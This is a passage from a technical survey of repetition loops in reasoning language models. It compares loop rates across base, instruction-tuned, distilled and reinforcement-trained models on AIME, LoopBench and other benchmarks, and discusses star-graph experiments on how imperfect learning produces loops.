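Loops also occur in tasks that need almost no deliberation. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe 496 scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. They counted a response as degenerate if it contained repeated text and ran to the token limit. The rate of degenerate responses was 2.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5.7% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, and 34% for gemma-3-4b. The Gemma model also transcribed the pages very poorly, which fits the idea that models repeat themselves when they can't do the task.

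Training on reference transcriptions reduced looping in most of the models, but in Qwen2.5-VL-3B it raised the number of degenerate pages from 3 to 16, even though the transcriptions improved overall. Further training that used loops as examples of bad output brought the number down to 7. These are small numbers from one model, but they suggest that imitation can increase looping even when the examples contain no hesitation or backtracking. A rise in looping after distillation therefore wouldn't prove that the student had learned it from the teacher's self-corrections.

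Model families still differ widely in how often they produce degenerate text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examined text that models generated without a chat template, the formatting that normally separates a user's request from the reply. Of all outputs, 6.8% contained degenerate text, but the rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. A reasoning model built on Qwen could therefore loop more than one built on DeepSeek for reasons unrelated to reasoning training.

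### What an inherited loop should look like

If loops in reasoning models are the same failure, they should share these features:

- **Growing confidence.** The probability of continuing should rise with each repetition. If a model is as undecided in the fortieth round as in the first, something else is keeping it there.
- **Sensitivity to temperature.** Greedy decoding should produce the most loops and sampling at temperature 1 far fewer. This is a weak test, because low temperature strengthens any preference.
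- **Fewer loops in stronger models.** Within a family, larger models and those with more pretraining should loop less. An exception wouldn't be decisive. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* found tight loops most visible in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, not in the smaller ones.
- **A link to difficulty.** Loops should appear mostly on problems the model can't solve, after it has run out of useful things to write. The Gemini trace doesn't fit this well.
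- **A drift toward exact repetition.** Older models sometimes reworded earlier text or changed details in a fixed template, but tended to end up repeating themselves verbatim. A wait spiral that keeps finding new wording for thousands of tokens has no close equivalent in these experiments. Duan and colleagues trace reasoning loops back to the older problem, but note that loops made of meaningful steps escape the deduplication methods that work on simple repeated phrases.
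- **Similar rates in the base model.** At the same temperature, length and difficulty, the base model should loop about as often as the reasoning model built from it. This comparison is hard to run fairly, because base models rarely write thousands of tokens of reasoning unprompted.

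## Loop rates in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

In January 2026, Duan and colleagues gave the same problems to two Qwen3 base models and the reasoning models built from them, then counted the loops, a comparison the case reports lack. In a study that first appeared in December 2025, Pipis and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones, and distilled students with their teacher, but tested no base models. The two teams defined loops differently, and the definition greatly affects the rates.

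### What counts as a loop

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive words or tokens (a 30-gram) appears in it at least 20 times. They use this strict threshold to avoid false alarms. When they counted any 10-gram that appeared 10 times, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser definition had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing the same algebraic expression.

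A threshold can also be too strict. Requiring 60 copies of a passage instead of 20 lowered the measured loop rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 37% to 22%. With responses limited to 30,000 tokens, a passage longer than 500 tokens could not reach 60 copies, and neither could a shorter one that started repeating too late.

Duan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop. A number loop is a repeating string of digits that takes up more than 500 tokens. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that repeats more than a set number of times.

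All these definitions depend on exact repetition, so they miss wait spirals that never settle into fixed wording. *EMO* (2026) adds a looser test, used to stop looping Llama models early. Once a response passes 4,000 tokens, the software checks how many new tokens appear in each of the last three 200-token windows, and stops the model if the rate has fallen below a tenth of its earlier level. On a calibration set, the test flagged 97% of degenerate responses and no normal ones. It should catch loops with small variations, but it would miss a spiral that keeps introducing new material.

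*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* shows that counting only exact loops can be misleading. Editing the larger models reduced their tight loops, but without a repetition penalty, most of the failures turned into wait spirals, in which the model keeps correcting itself in different words and doesn't finish. A detector that looks for verbatim repetition would count this as an improvement, so a low loop rate doesn't show that a model is free of wait spirals.

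### Reasoning models on competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues used the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They collected 20 responses to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with no repetition penalty. At temperature 0, the rates were as follows:

| Model | Reasoning training | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
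| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distillation from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distillation from QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Extensive reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitation of data from OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

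These rates are less precise than they would be with 1,200 independent responses per model. At temperature 0, a model's responses to the same problem vary only because of small numerical differences between runs. QwQ-32B, for example, produced only two different continuations when it continued the same passage five times. The effective sample is therefore not much larger than 60 problems, so a rate of 37% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The gap between 4% and 37% is too large to be chance, but the gap between 43% and 45% could easily be.

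The rates are also close to a worst case, because looping fell as temperature rose in every model and largely disappeared at higher temperatures, as it had in GPT-2. Smaller models and distilled students also looped more on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, so the pattern isn't limited to mathematics.

To measure the effect of difficulty, the researchers ranked each contest's 15 problems by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared looping at temperature 0 on the easiest five and the hardest five. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 13% of responses to easy problems and 51% of responses to hard ones. Inherited looping should increase with difficulty like this, though some of the increase may arise because responses to hard problems are longer.

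The Phi-4 reasoning models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, began to present it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. They reached the answer more often on easy problems, so they had more chances to get stuck presenting it. The Gemini model in the code editor Cursor, which kept writing that it was done, seems to have failed in the same way. Uncertainty can't easily explain either case, since the models had already finished the hard part. Pipis and colleagues note that Phi-4-reasoning was trained on o3-mini's outputs, while the other student models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ, but they don't claim to have found the cause.

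The comparison with instruction-tuned models suggests that reasoning training causes looping, but differences in token limits may explain part of the gap. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct barely looped, while the reasoning models in the same families looped heavily, even though the definition of a loop was looser for the instruction-tuned models, with 10 copies enough to count. However, the limit was 14,000 tokens for Phi-4 and 3,000 for the Qwen mathematics model, compared with 30,000 for the reasoning models. Two other instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had the full 30,000 tokens and did loop, though less than their reasoning counterparts. With only four instruction-tuned models, the link between token limits and looping could be a coincidence.

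QwQ-32B is evidence against the theory that reasoning training in general causes looping. It writes long traces but loops less than either of the two models distilled from it. Size explains part of the gap, since those models have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is as large as QwQ-32B and looped about nine times as often. This is probably because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on another model's traces, while QwQ-32B was trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Qwen hasn't published enough about QwQ's training to confirm this, and the two models were also trained on different data. A small amount of reinforcement learning may not be enough, since the light version given to Phi-4-reasoning-plus made no measurable difference.

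### Number loops and statement loops

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench to provoke loops. They used GPT-5 to generate its 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three are arithmetic tasks that require hundreds of digits: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which finds roots by successive approximation. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path-finding on a grid with obstacles, puzzles about who is lying, and puzzles in which logicians infer hidden numbers from what others don't know. The instructions require the model to show every step, usually more than 100.

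At temperature 0.6, with a mild repetition penalty for all models, the results included these:

| Model | Type | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 20.57% | 1.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.86% | 10.43% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Base | 20.57% | 0.19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 21.99% | 5.43% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Base | 13.52% | 2.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 17.91% | 2.86% |
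| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 16.86% | 24.57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 24.76% | 0.57% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 24.29% | 5.77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.00% | 36.00% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.14% | 44.86% |

Number loops are about as common in base models as in reasoning models, but statement loops are more common in reasoning models. At this temperature, Qwen3-32B had the lowest statement loop rate of the reasoning models, 4.29%, which was still higher than the rate for any of the eight base and instruction-tuned models.

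This comparison is the most direct evidence available on whether loops are inherited, because it tests base and reasoning models on the same problems, with the same decoding settings and the same detector. Statement loops were rare in the base models and increased in the reasoning models, while number loops did not increase. This pattern doesn't fit a general increase in repetition from reasoning training, or a weakness simply kept from the base model. The number loops also act as a control. A fault in the detector or an unlucky choice of temperature would probably have affected both kinds, so it is unlikely to explain why only one increased.

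The control is imperfect because some number loops may be correct answers. One problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. Qwen's models use one token per digit, so a correct answer from one of them would count as a number loop. The more problems there are like this, the more the similar rates may reflect the arithmetic rather than a shared weakness.

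### Could longer responses explain the difference?

Reasoning models write more, and both teams report loops per response, not per thousand tokens. The simplest way to test the effect of length is to assume that the risk of a statement loop is the same at every token, and to calculate how much longer the reasoning model's responses would have to be. For Qwen3-8B and its base model, the ratio is

$$\frac{\ln(1-0.1043)}{\ln(1-0.0171)}\approx 6.4$$

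A reasoning trace could easily be six times as long as a base model's response, so length alone might explain the difference in loop rates between this pair. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 10 for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is also possible.

It gives 78 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. If the distilled model averaged 20,000 tokens, the instruction-tuned one would have to average about 260, on problems that require hundreds of digits or more than 100 steps. That is hard to believe, even though the instruction-tuned model's rate is based on only four loops. The risk per token may rise as a trace gets longer, so a smaller difference in length could explain the gap. Still, the distilled models seem to loop more than their length can explain, while it is unclear whether Qwen3-8B and QwQ do.

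Duan and colleagues also ran six of the commercial models with thinking mode on and off. Statement loops were more common with thinking on in all six. The rate for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was 4.86% with thinking and 1.37% without, and for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus it was 1.14% and 0.29%. Number loops were less common with thinking on in five of the six. Most of the statement-loop rates represent only a handful of responses, and some companies show users a summary of the reasoning, which could hide loops.

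When switching modes doesn't change a model's weights, training can't explain the difference between the two modes. Writing the reasoning trace must make loops more likely, because of either its length or its content. This fits the combined explanation, in which reasoning training leads models into situations where they loop, better than the idea that training makes a model more prone to statement loops whatever it is writing.

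### Decoding settings and exposure to reasoning traces

All the open models on LoopBench ran at the same settings, so a difference in settings can't have produced the gap between base and reasoning models. The settings do determine how large it is:

| Statement loops on LoopBench | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.43% | 1.71% | 0.29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.28% | 10.43% | 2.14% |
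| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.43% | 44.86% | 3.86% |
| QwQ-32B | 7.86% | 5.77% | 2.12% |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | 8.28% | 2.05% | 6.00% |

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B both have more statement loops than their base models at every temperature. The clean division between reasoning models and all others exists only at temperature 0.6. At temperature 0.1, the Gemma base model has more statement loops than four of the twelve reasoning models, including QwQ, and at temperature 1 it exceeds ten of the twelve. Base models can therefore produce statement loops without reasoning training, so it is more accurate to call these loops rare in base models than absent.

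Temperature 1 also removed most of the distilled model's excess, lowering its rate from 61.43% to 3.86%, so a moderate amount of randomness was usually enough to prevent or break the loops. It was less effective against number loops, which still appeared in 14.86% of the model's responses.

The repetition penalty probably lowered all the rates. On the 30 AIME problems from 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 16.66% of responses at temperature 0.1 with the penalty. Pipis and colleagues found 49% for the same model at temperature 0 without it, although they used a different definition of looping and twice as many problems. The penalty may also have been less effective in long responses, because after thousands of tokens it applies to almost every common word and does little to favour a new sentence over a repeated one. Reasoning models may therefore have had less protection from looping than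 base models that wrote shorter responses.

The base models may also have learned from reasoning traces during pretraining, as K2 Horizon did, and this could confound the comparison. Qwen3 came out in 2025, when such traces were already common. Exposure to them should make a base model behave more like a reasoning model, so it would shrink the gap rather than create it. But the traces might explain the few statement loops that Qwen's base models produced. Gemma-2-27B's statement loops are hard to explain this way, because Google released the model in June 2024, before the first reasoning models.

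### How far the result extends beyond LoopBench

Other benchmarks support the split only in part. On AIME 2025, each problem is 3.33% of the total, and at temperature 0.6 no model of any type looped on more than three problems. Qwen3-8B had one statement loop and its base model had none, while the reverse was true for Qwen3-14B and its base model. These counts are too small to support any conclusion.

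Duan and colleagues also used 200 questions from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level material in many disciplines. At temperature 0.1, the four models that DeepSeek distilled from the original R1 produced statement loops in 10% to 12% of responses, compared with 0.5% to 3% for the three base models. So the distilled models loop more often even on problems that weren't chosen to cause loops. This may not be true of Qwen3-8B, which produced no statement loops at this temperature, while its base model produced six. At 0.6, Qwen3-8B produced three and its base model produced none.

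The distilled R1 models therefore provide strong evidence that some reasoning training greatly increases statement loops, but Duan and colleagues didn't test the base models from which DeepSeek made them. The increase is smaller in the two pairs that include a base model, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. It is clear only on LoopBench, and length might explain it.

### The disagreement over size and distillation

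Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models loop more than larger ones and that distilled models loop more than their teachers, and they attribute both to imperfect learning. But Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size or distillation, and they conclude that limited capacity isn't the cause.

Counting statement loops and number loops separately resolves much of the disagreement about how model size affects looping. On LoopBench at temperature 0.6, statement loops fell from 10.43% in Qwen3-8B to 5.43% in the 14B model and 4.29% in the 32B model. Number loops rose from 18.86% to 21.99% to 26.43%, so the total barely changed. Number loops may have risen because larger models are better at completing long strings of correct digits, which the detector then flags. Statement loops also fell in the distilled Qwen models, from 44.86% at 7 billion parameters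 to 36.00% at 32 billion. Pooling all the models hides these trends because loop rates differ much more between families than within them. For example, Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, had more statement loops than Qwen3-8B.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is the main evidence that distilled models don't have to loop heavily. DeepSeek made it in May 2025 by training Qwen3-8B-Base on traces from its updated R1. It had statement loops in 6.29% of LoopBench responses, fewer than Qwen's own reasoning version of the same base model. The models DeepSeek distilled in January 2025 ranged from 24.57% to 44.86%. Both the base model and the teacher had changed by May, so we can't tell which caused the improvement.

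This doesn't contradict the narrower finding that students loop more than their own teachers. But both OpenThinker3 students are much smaller than QwQ-32B, so the gap could come from imitation, from size, or from the difficulty a small model has in imitating a large one. Testing a student as large as its teacher would help separate these explanations.

### Loop rates at successive stages of training

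Some developers now publish loop rates for each stage of training. In January 2026, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gave four loop rates for a small reasoning model designed to run on phones. The first is for mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on more selective text. In Liquid AI's earlier experiments, that text included reasoning traces. Preference training then teaches the model to favour better responses over worse ones.

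| Stage | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| After mid-training | 15.74% |
| After imitation of reasoning traces | 14.98% |
| After preference training | 4.32% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

The loop rate didn't jump at the second stage, as one would expect if imitating traces created the loops. But the model may already have seen traces in mid-training, and Liquid AI gives no figure for the model before mid-training, so the loops could come from ordinary pretraining or from an earlier round of imitation. The later decline doesn't show that reinforcement learning prevents loops by itself, because Liquid AI used looping responses as the examples to avoid in preference training and penalized repeated phrases early in reinforcement learning.

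*Jais 3* gives loop rates after each training stage for six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. After continued pretraining on Arabic and English and then training to imitate example responses, the models looped in 13.8% of generations on average, and the smallest looped in 31.1%. The developers then used final token preference optimization, which teaches a model to choose a different token at the point where a loop would begin. The average then fell to 1.2%, and to 0.6% after reinforcement learning. K2 Horizon's developers had already used this method on the small models that the Jais Team started from, so the renewed next-token training probably brought the loops back in those models.

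An experiment on agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, gives clearer evidence that imitation can increase looping. *DeLoop* (2026) used preference training to discourage Qwen3-8B from repeating actions, which lowered its loop rate to 6.5%. Training the model to imitate successful solutions then raised the rate to 29.7%, and another round of preference training lowered it to 2.3%. Repeated actions aren't the same as repeated text, but as in the page-transcription experiment, looping rose even though the training examples were good.

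Reinforcement learning made the Jais models' text more predictable, but every model looped less than before. The typical probability of a chosen token rose from 36–61% to 66–94%, which should increase looping, other things being equal. One of the rewards limited the score of repetitive answers, but only in Arabic grammar exercises. The models already had few loops before reinforcement learning, so the result shows that it didn't undo an earlier reduction in looping, but is only weak evidence of how it would affect a model that still looped often.

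## How imperfect learning produces loops: theory and synthetic experiments

Distilled models loop more than the teachers whose traces they imitate. Pipis and colleagues treat this gap as a clue to the cause, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher. They propose two ways that errors in learning could cause loops, and they tested both on small Transformers trained from scratch on an artificial task where they knew the correct probability of every step.

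### Why an easy step can beat a hard one

Suppose that at some point in a proof, a teacher writes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact the other 30%. Greedy decoding from the teacher always makes progress. If a student learns how often the teacher restates facts but not how to find the correct next step, the student can loop even though the teacher doesn't.

Proposition 3.1 of Pipis and colleagues proves this for an extreme case. There are $n$ equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct step. In every context, the training data contains the correct step with probability $1-p$ and an easy step, which is the same everywhere, with probability $p$. The student can't tell the contexts apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the hard ones. Next-token training minimizes the average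 loss

$$\ell=-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't lower the loss. This requires $p/q_0$ to equal $(1-p)/(nq_i)$ for every hard step. Since the probabilities must also add up to 1, the only solution is

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

The student therefore learns the easy step's frequency correctly but splits the remaining probability among the steps it confuses. If $p$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 2, each hard step gets 0.35, and greedy decoding still moves forward, though it may pick the wrong step. If $n$ is 5, each hard step gets 0.14, and greedy decoding picks the easy step. If that step is cyclic, it returns the model to much the same position, where greedy decoding picks it again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, although the model does not weigh risks.

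The model favors the easy step whenever $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$. At $p=0.3$, three confusable steps are enough. If only 1% of steps in the training data are cyclic, at least 100 are needed. Instruction-tuned models, whose training data contains few cyclic steps, should therefore loop less.

Temperature matters because the student errs in how it divides the probability of moving forward. With five confusable steps, it takes the cyclic step 30% of the time at temperature 1, no more often than the teacher. This rises to 48% at temperature 0.5 and 90% at 0.2.

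The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of "the" and 70 possible names. Unlike the name in that example, the correct step here is predictable, so a better student would stop looping.

In text, the mechanism causes a loop only if the candidate steps differ within their first few tokens. Pipis and colleagues treat a reasoning step as a chunk of tokens and argue that the proposition applies directly to chunks, but greedy decoding picks one token at a time. If all five candidate steps begin with "Therefore", that word keeps their combined 70% probability, and the model moves forward, perhaps with the wrong step.

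### The star-graph experiments

To test the mechanism, Pipis and colleagues adapted a path-finding task from Bachmann and Nagarajan. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths of four edges each lead out from the root, with the goal at the end of one. The prompt lists the edges using random node labels and names the start and the goal. The model then writes a walk, one node per token. In the training walks, each step moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3.

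Only the choice at the root is hard, because the model has to work out which of five edges eventually leads to the goal. Everywhere else, a single edge leads onward, and the model can look it up in the list. The Transformer has 85 million parameters, enough to represent the solution, but it doesn't learn the solution in training.

With greedy decoding, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.48% of graphs, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random and following it. At higher temperatures it looped much less, but its accuracy rose only to about chance. When each path was two edges long, the same architecture solved nearly every graph and didn't loop under greedy decoding. The training walks still contained 30% resets, so cyclic steps in the training data aren't enough to cause loops.

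A Transformer can attend to its whole walk so far, so it could have learned to act differently on its tenth visit to the root than on its first. The proposition doesn't account for this, but its prediction is roughly right. At temperature 0.2, a model with no memory and the probabilities above would reset about nine times before leaving the root. The trained model averaged 6.16 resets, perhaps because its probability of resetting tended to fall over successive visits.

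In a variant of the task, the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths. At the root, they took the correct path with probability 0.5, took one of the other four with a total probability of 0.2, and reset with probability 0.3. This let the model try another path after one failed. At temperature 1, it reached the goal in 72.25% of graphs but averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Randomness got the model out of loops but did not improve its predictions of which path to take. Similarly, OpenThinker3 students still write longer traces than QwQ-32B at temperatures where loops have largely disappeared.

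These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Taehyun Kim found that the original code hadn't masked padding, the filler tokens that make training sequences equal in length, so the researchers retrained the affected models. The new results still support both mechanisms, but they differ on how strongly looping examples affect the second mechanism and when models overestimate the cyclic step.

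In the corrected results, that overestimation appears early in training and in models that are too small. On a version of the task with two-edge paths, a 12-layer model gave the reset an average probability of 0.286 at the root, close to the correct 0.3. A two-layer model gave it 0.472 and a one-layer model 0.745. These averages give extra weight to long loops, but when each walk is weighted equally, the two-layer and one-layer models still average 0.356 and 0.532. Under greedy decoding, the one-layer model averaged about 53 resets per walk, the two-layer model about 10, and the 12-layer model none. Limited capacity can therefore cause loops on a task that a larger model learns, which fits the higher loop rates of small reasoning models.

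### Errors that persist over time

Loops can also arise when every step is easy to learn. In another experiment, each training walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start only if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, perhaps 0.25 for one path and 0.15 for another.

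At temperature 1, these errors had little effect on the length of the model's walks, which averaged 29.56 steps compared with the teacher's 29.92. Greedy decoding, however, always takes the most probable path, even if it is only slightly more probable than the others, and that path was the same on 80.46% of consecutive visits to the root. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 44.43% of graphs, about what one would expect if it tried only two of the five paths.

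Self-reinforcement may explain part of the persistence, by making a path more probable once it is in the model's context. But the second-ranked choice also persisted, on 60.29% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never selects it. Some of the persistence must therefore come from how the model processes the graph, independently of the path it took.

A small change to the training walks removed these loops. Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of any path already visited by 0.1 and shared the difference among the unvisited ones. After one failed attempt, the failed path had a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.225. This gap is larger than the model's typical error, so greedy decoding never revisited a path and always reached the goal. In good reasoning traces, untried approaches are presumably also more likely than failed ones, since a competent teacher seldom retries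 a failed approach unchanged. If so, small persistent errors may cause fewer loops in text than on these graphs.

But a hard choice can reverse that preference. In a version with ten paths, the teacher took the correct one half the time and four of the nine wrong ones 12.5% of the time each. Once the model has tried a wrong path, it can identify that path as one the teacher takes 12.5% of the time. It can't distinguish the other nine, so it splits the remaining 87.5% evenly among them, about 9.7% each, which makes the path that just failed the most likely choice. Greedy decoding reached the goal in only 15% of these graphs, compared with 79.8% at temperature 1.

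Real reasoning models often go back to failed approaches too. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and counted how many of their incorrect solutions to AIME 2025 problems repeatedly resumed from a point the model had already found to be wrong. With greedy decoding, 83% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's incorrect solutions did so, as did 52% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. With nucleus sampling, the figures were 48% and 38%. Either mechanism could produce this pattern. The percentages also cover only failed attempts, so they don't show that returning to a rejected step caused the failure.

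### How a few looping examples make a loop permanent

When Pipis and colleagues trained models only on ordinary walks with resets, the probability of another reset stayed about the same or fell with repetition. In GPT-2 and later language models, by contrast, repetition strongly reinforces itself.

The researchers then replaced 0.1% of the training walks with walks that went back and forth between the start and the root. The model behaved normally at first, but after several resets the probability of another reset rose toward 1. The average number of resets rose from 6.16 to 33.52 at temperature 0.2 in the version without exploration, and accuracy fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

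Even a perfect learner would do this. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the root and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk always does. For a model at the root after $k$ such round trips, the odds that it is in a looping walk are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999\times 0.7\times 0.21^{k}}$$

This makes the correct probability of another reset 30% on the first visit, 60% after four resets and 96% after six. Errors in learning can explain why a model starts to loop, but its growing confidence may accurately reflect its training data. More accurate learning could therefore prevent loops from starting without making any that do start easier to escape.

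Under nucleus sampling, such a loop becomes inescapable sooner at a low temperature. Chen and Wang show that if software applies a temperature of 0.7 before nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, a token needs a probability of only about 0.82, rather than 0.9, to become the only choice. In the example above, the loop would become inescapable after five resets instead of six. They also prove that even under plain sampling, a loop can last forever if the chance of escape shrinks fast enough with each repetition.

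Looping examples had less effect on the loops caused by small persistent errors. They had to make up 1% of the training walks before the model's confidence grew with repetition, and even then, sampling at positive temperatures usually broke the repetition before confidence could build up. Pretraining text contains repetitive passages, but these percentages refer to complete walks on a toy task, so they don't show how much repetition a real corpus would need to produce the same effect.

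### Teacher and student continue the same trace

Pipis and colleagues also looked for the mechanisms in real traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, including the one described earlier that gets stuck on the alphabetical order of letter pairs. The problem is to find the probability that, when the letters A to L are divided into six pairs, the alphabetically last pair contains G. The researchers cut the trace where the final loop began and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there.

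With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. GPT-5 then checked 50 continuations from each model, sampled at temperature 0.7, for a key insight, such as that no pair can consist of two letters after G. Such an insight appeared in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8. The student rarely made progress from a point where the teacher usually did, as the hardness mechanism predicts.

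In another problem, the student made an algebra mistake, reached a contradiction, and repeated the same derivation several times. All 50 of the teacher's continuations from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7 corrected the mistake, compared with 19 of the student's. The student eventually got past this point but got stuck again while listing sets of three digits that add up to 17.

At this later point, all five greedy continuations from the teacher, QwQ, also looped, repeating the same lines as the student's. At temperature 0.7, however, QwQ made progress in 34 of 50 cases, compared with 10 for the student. QwQ may have its own learning errors, but the text it was continuing already contained several rounds of repetition, which may also have led it into the loop. A cleaner test would give QwQ the same unfinished list without the preceding repetition.

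The comparison has other limits. QwQ has about 20 times as many parameters as the student, so its advantage could come from size rather than anything specific to imitation. The researchers also didn't estimate the probability of each possible next step, so they couldn't confirm that the student had spread its probability over many alternatives. And the test can't show whether distillation created the weakness, because they didn't have the student's own base model continue the traces.

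### What the experiments imply about inheritance

The star-graph models looped without any pretraining on human text, so loops don't require a prior learned from human writing. But this doesn't mean that reasoning training produces them, because the models learned by predicting the next token of example sequences, as base models do in pretraining and students do in distillation.

A base model should therefore be susceptible to the same errors, because its corpus is full of next words that are hard to predict and copying earlier text is easy to learn. Ivgi and colleagues' finding that models repeat items once they run out of facts fits this account. Reasoning traces add many more cyclic steps, and the proposition implies that this can make a large difference even if the model's ability to find the next step stays the same.

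This supports a version of the combined explanation in which reasoning training makes an existing kind of error more likely to start a loop. The reasoning model could inherit particular errors from its base model, or make new errors of the same kind while imitating traces. The star-graph experiments can't distinguish these cases because each model was trained in only one stage.

Pipis and colleagues suggest that the hardness mechanism could also affect reinforcement learning. When a developer rewards a model's correct attempts, the model in effect learns to imitate its own best outputs, and may learn some of their steps badly. They didn't test this on star graphs, so their experiments are much stronger evidence about distillation than about reinforcement learning.

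Imitation can also fail over long traces without any cyclic steps. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, studied a model that learns a method for improving a numerical estimate by repeated small corrections. It trains on a fixed number of corrections and then has to continue beyond that number. In the simplest case, a component $z$ of the estimate that should settle down instead changes at each step by

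$$z_{t+1}=rz_t+c$$

If $r$ is 1, each step adds the same amount to the error, which grows steadily. If $r$ is greater than 1, each step also magnifies the existing error, so the error grows exponentially. With enough training traces, the model learns the correct method and can continue it well beyond the length of the traces. But when each problem supplies few examples, adding traces can first turn steady growth into exponential growth and only later remove the error.

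This makes loop rates at successive stages of training harder to interpret. If failures rise after a developer adds reasoning traces, the cause might be too few traces rather than their content. The analogy is loose, however, because this model passes along a list of numbers instead of writing text, and it fails through a growing error rather than a loop.

### Does difficulty itself make reasoning long?

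A star graph is hard for a Transformer to learn but easy to solve, since an ordinary program can trace the path back from the goal. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) study problems that are hard to solve and argue that slow reasoning is "an inevitable consequence of problem hardness".

Researchers studied models that repeatedly update a hidden state, an array of numbers that encodes the current attempt at a solution. The tasks included Sudoku, mazes and arithmetic puzzles. For each puzzle, they started a model from many slightly different hidden states and counted the updates before its answer stopped changing. On hard puzzles, a tiny change in the starting state could greatly increase the count. The slow runs stayed near almost correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit, before reaching the solution.

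Lai and colleagues also followed a small model through training on systems of equations. At first, it settled quickly on wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, it learned to solve the problems, and wrong answers then only slowed it down temporarily. Long deliberation was therefore a side effect of being able to leave a wrong answer, unlike a loop caused by failing to learn the next step.

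This account could apply to a reasoning model that explores several plausible solutions at length, but it explains endless loops poorly. The experiments used only hidden-state models, without written chains of thought. The researchers also excluded from their main statistics any set of runs in which more than 1% reached the limit on updates, so the results describe runs that succeeded slowly. The runs they studied were highly sensitive to small changes, whereas a verbatim loop becomes more predictable as it continues.

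Even in hidden-state models, whether extra computation does harm depends on the model's design as well as the problem's difficulty. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, compared two such models on the same Sudoku puzzles. One passed only its latest hidden state to the next update, while the other kept a weighted summary of earlier states. Of the puzzles that both models had solved, the first lost 19.7% within 36 further updates and the second lost none.

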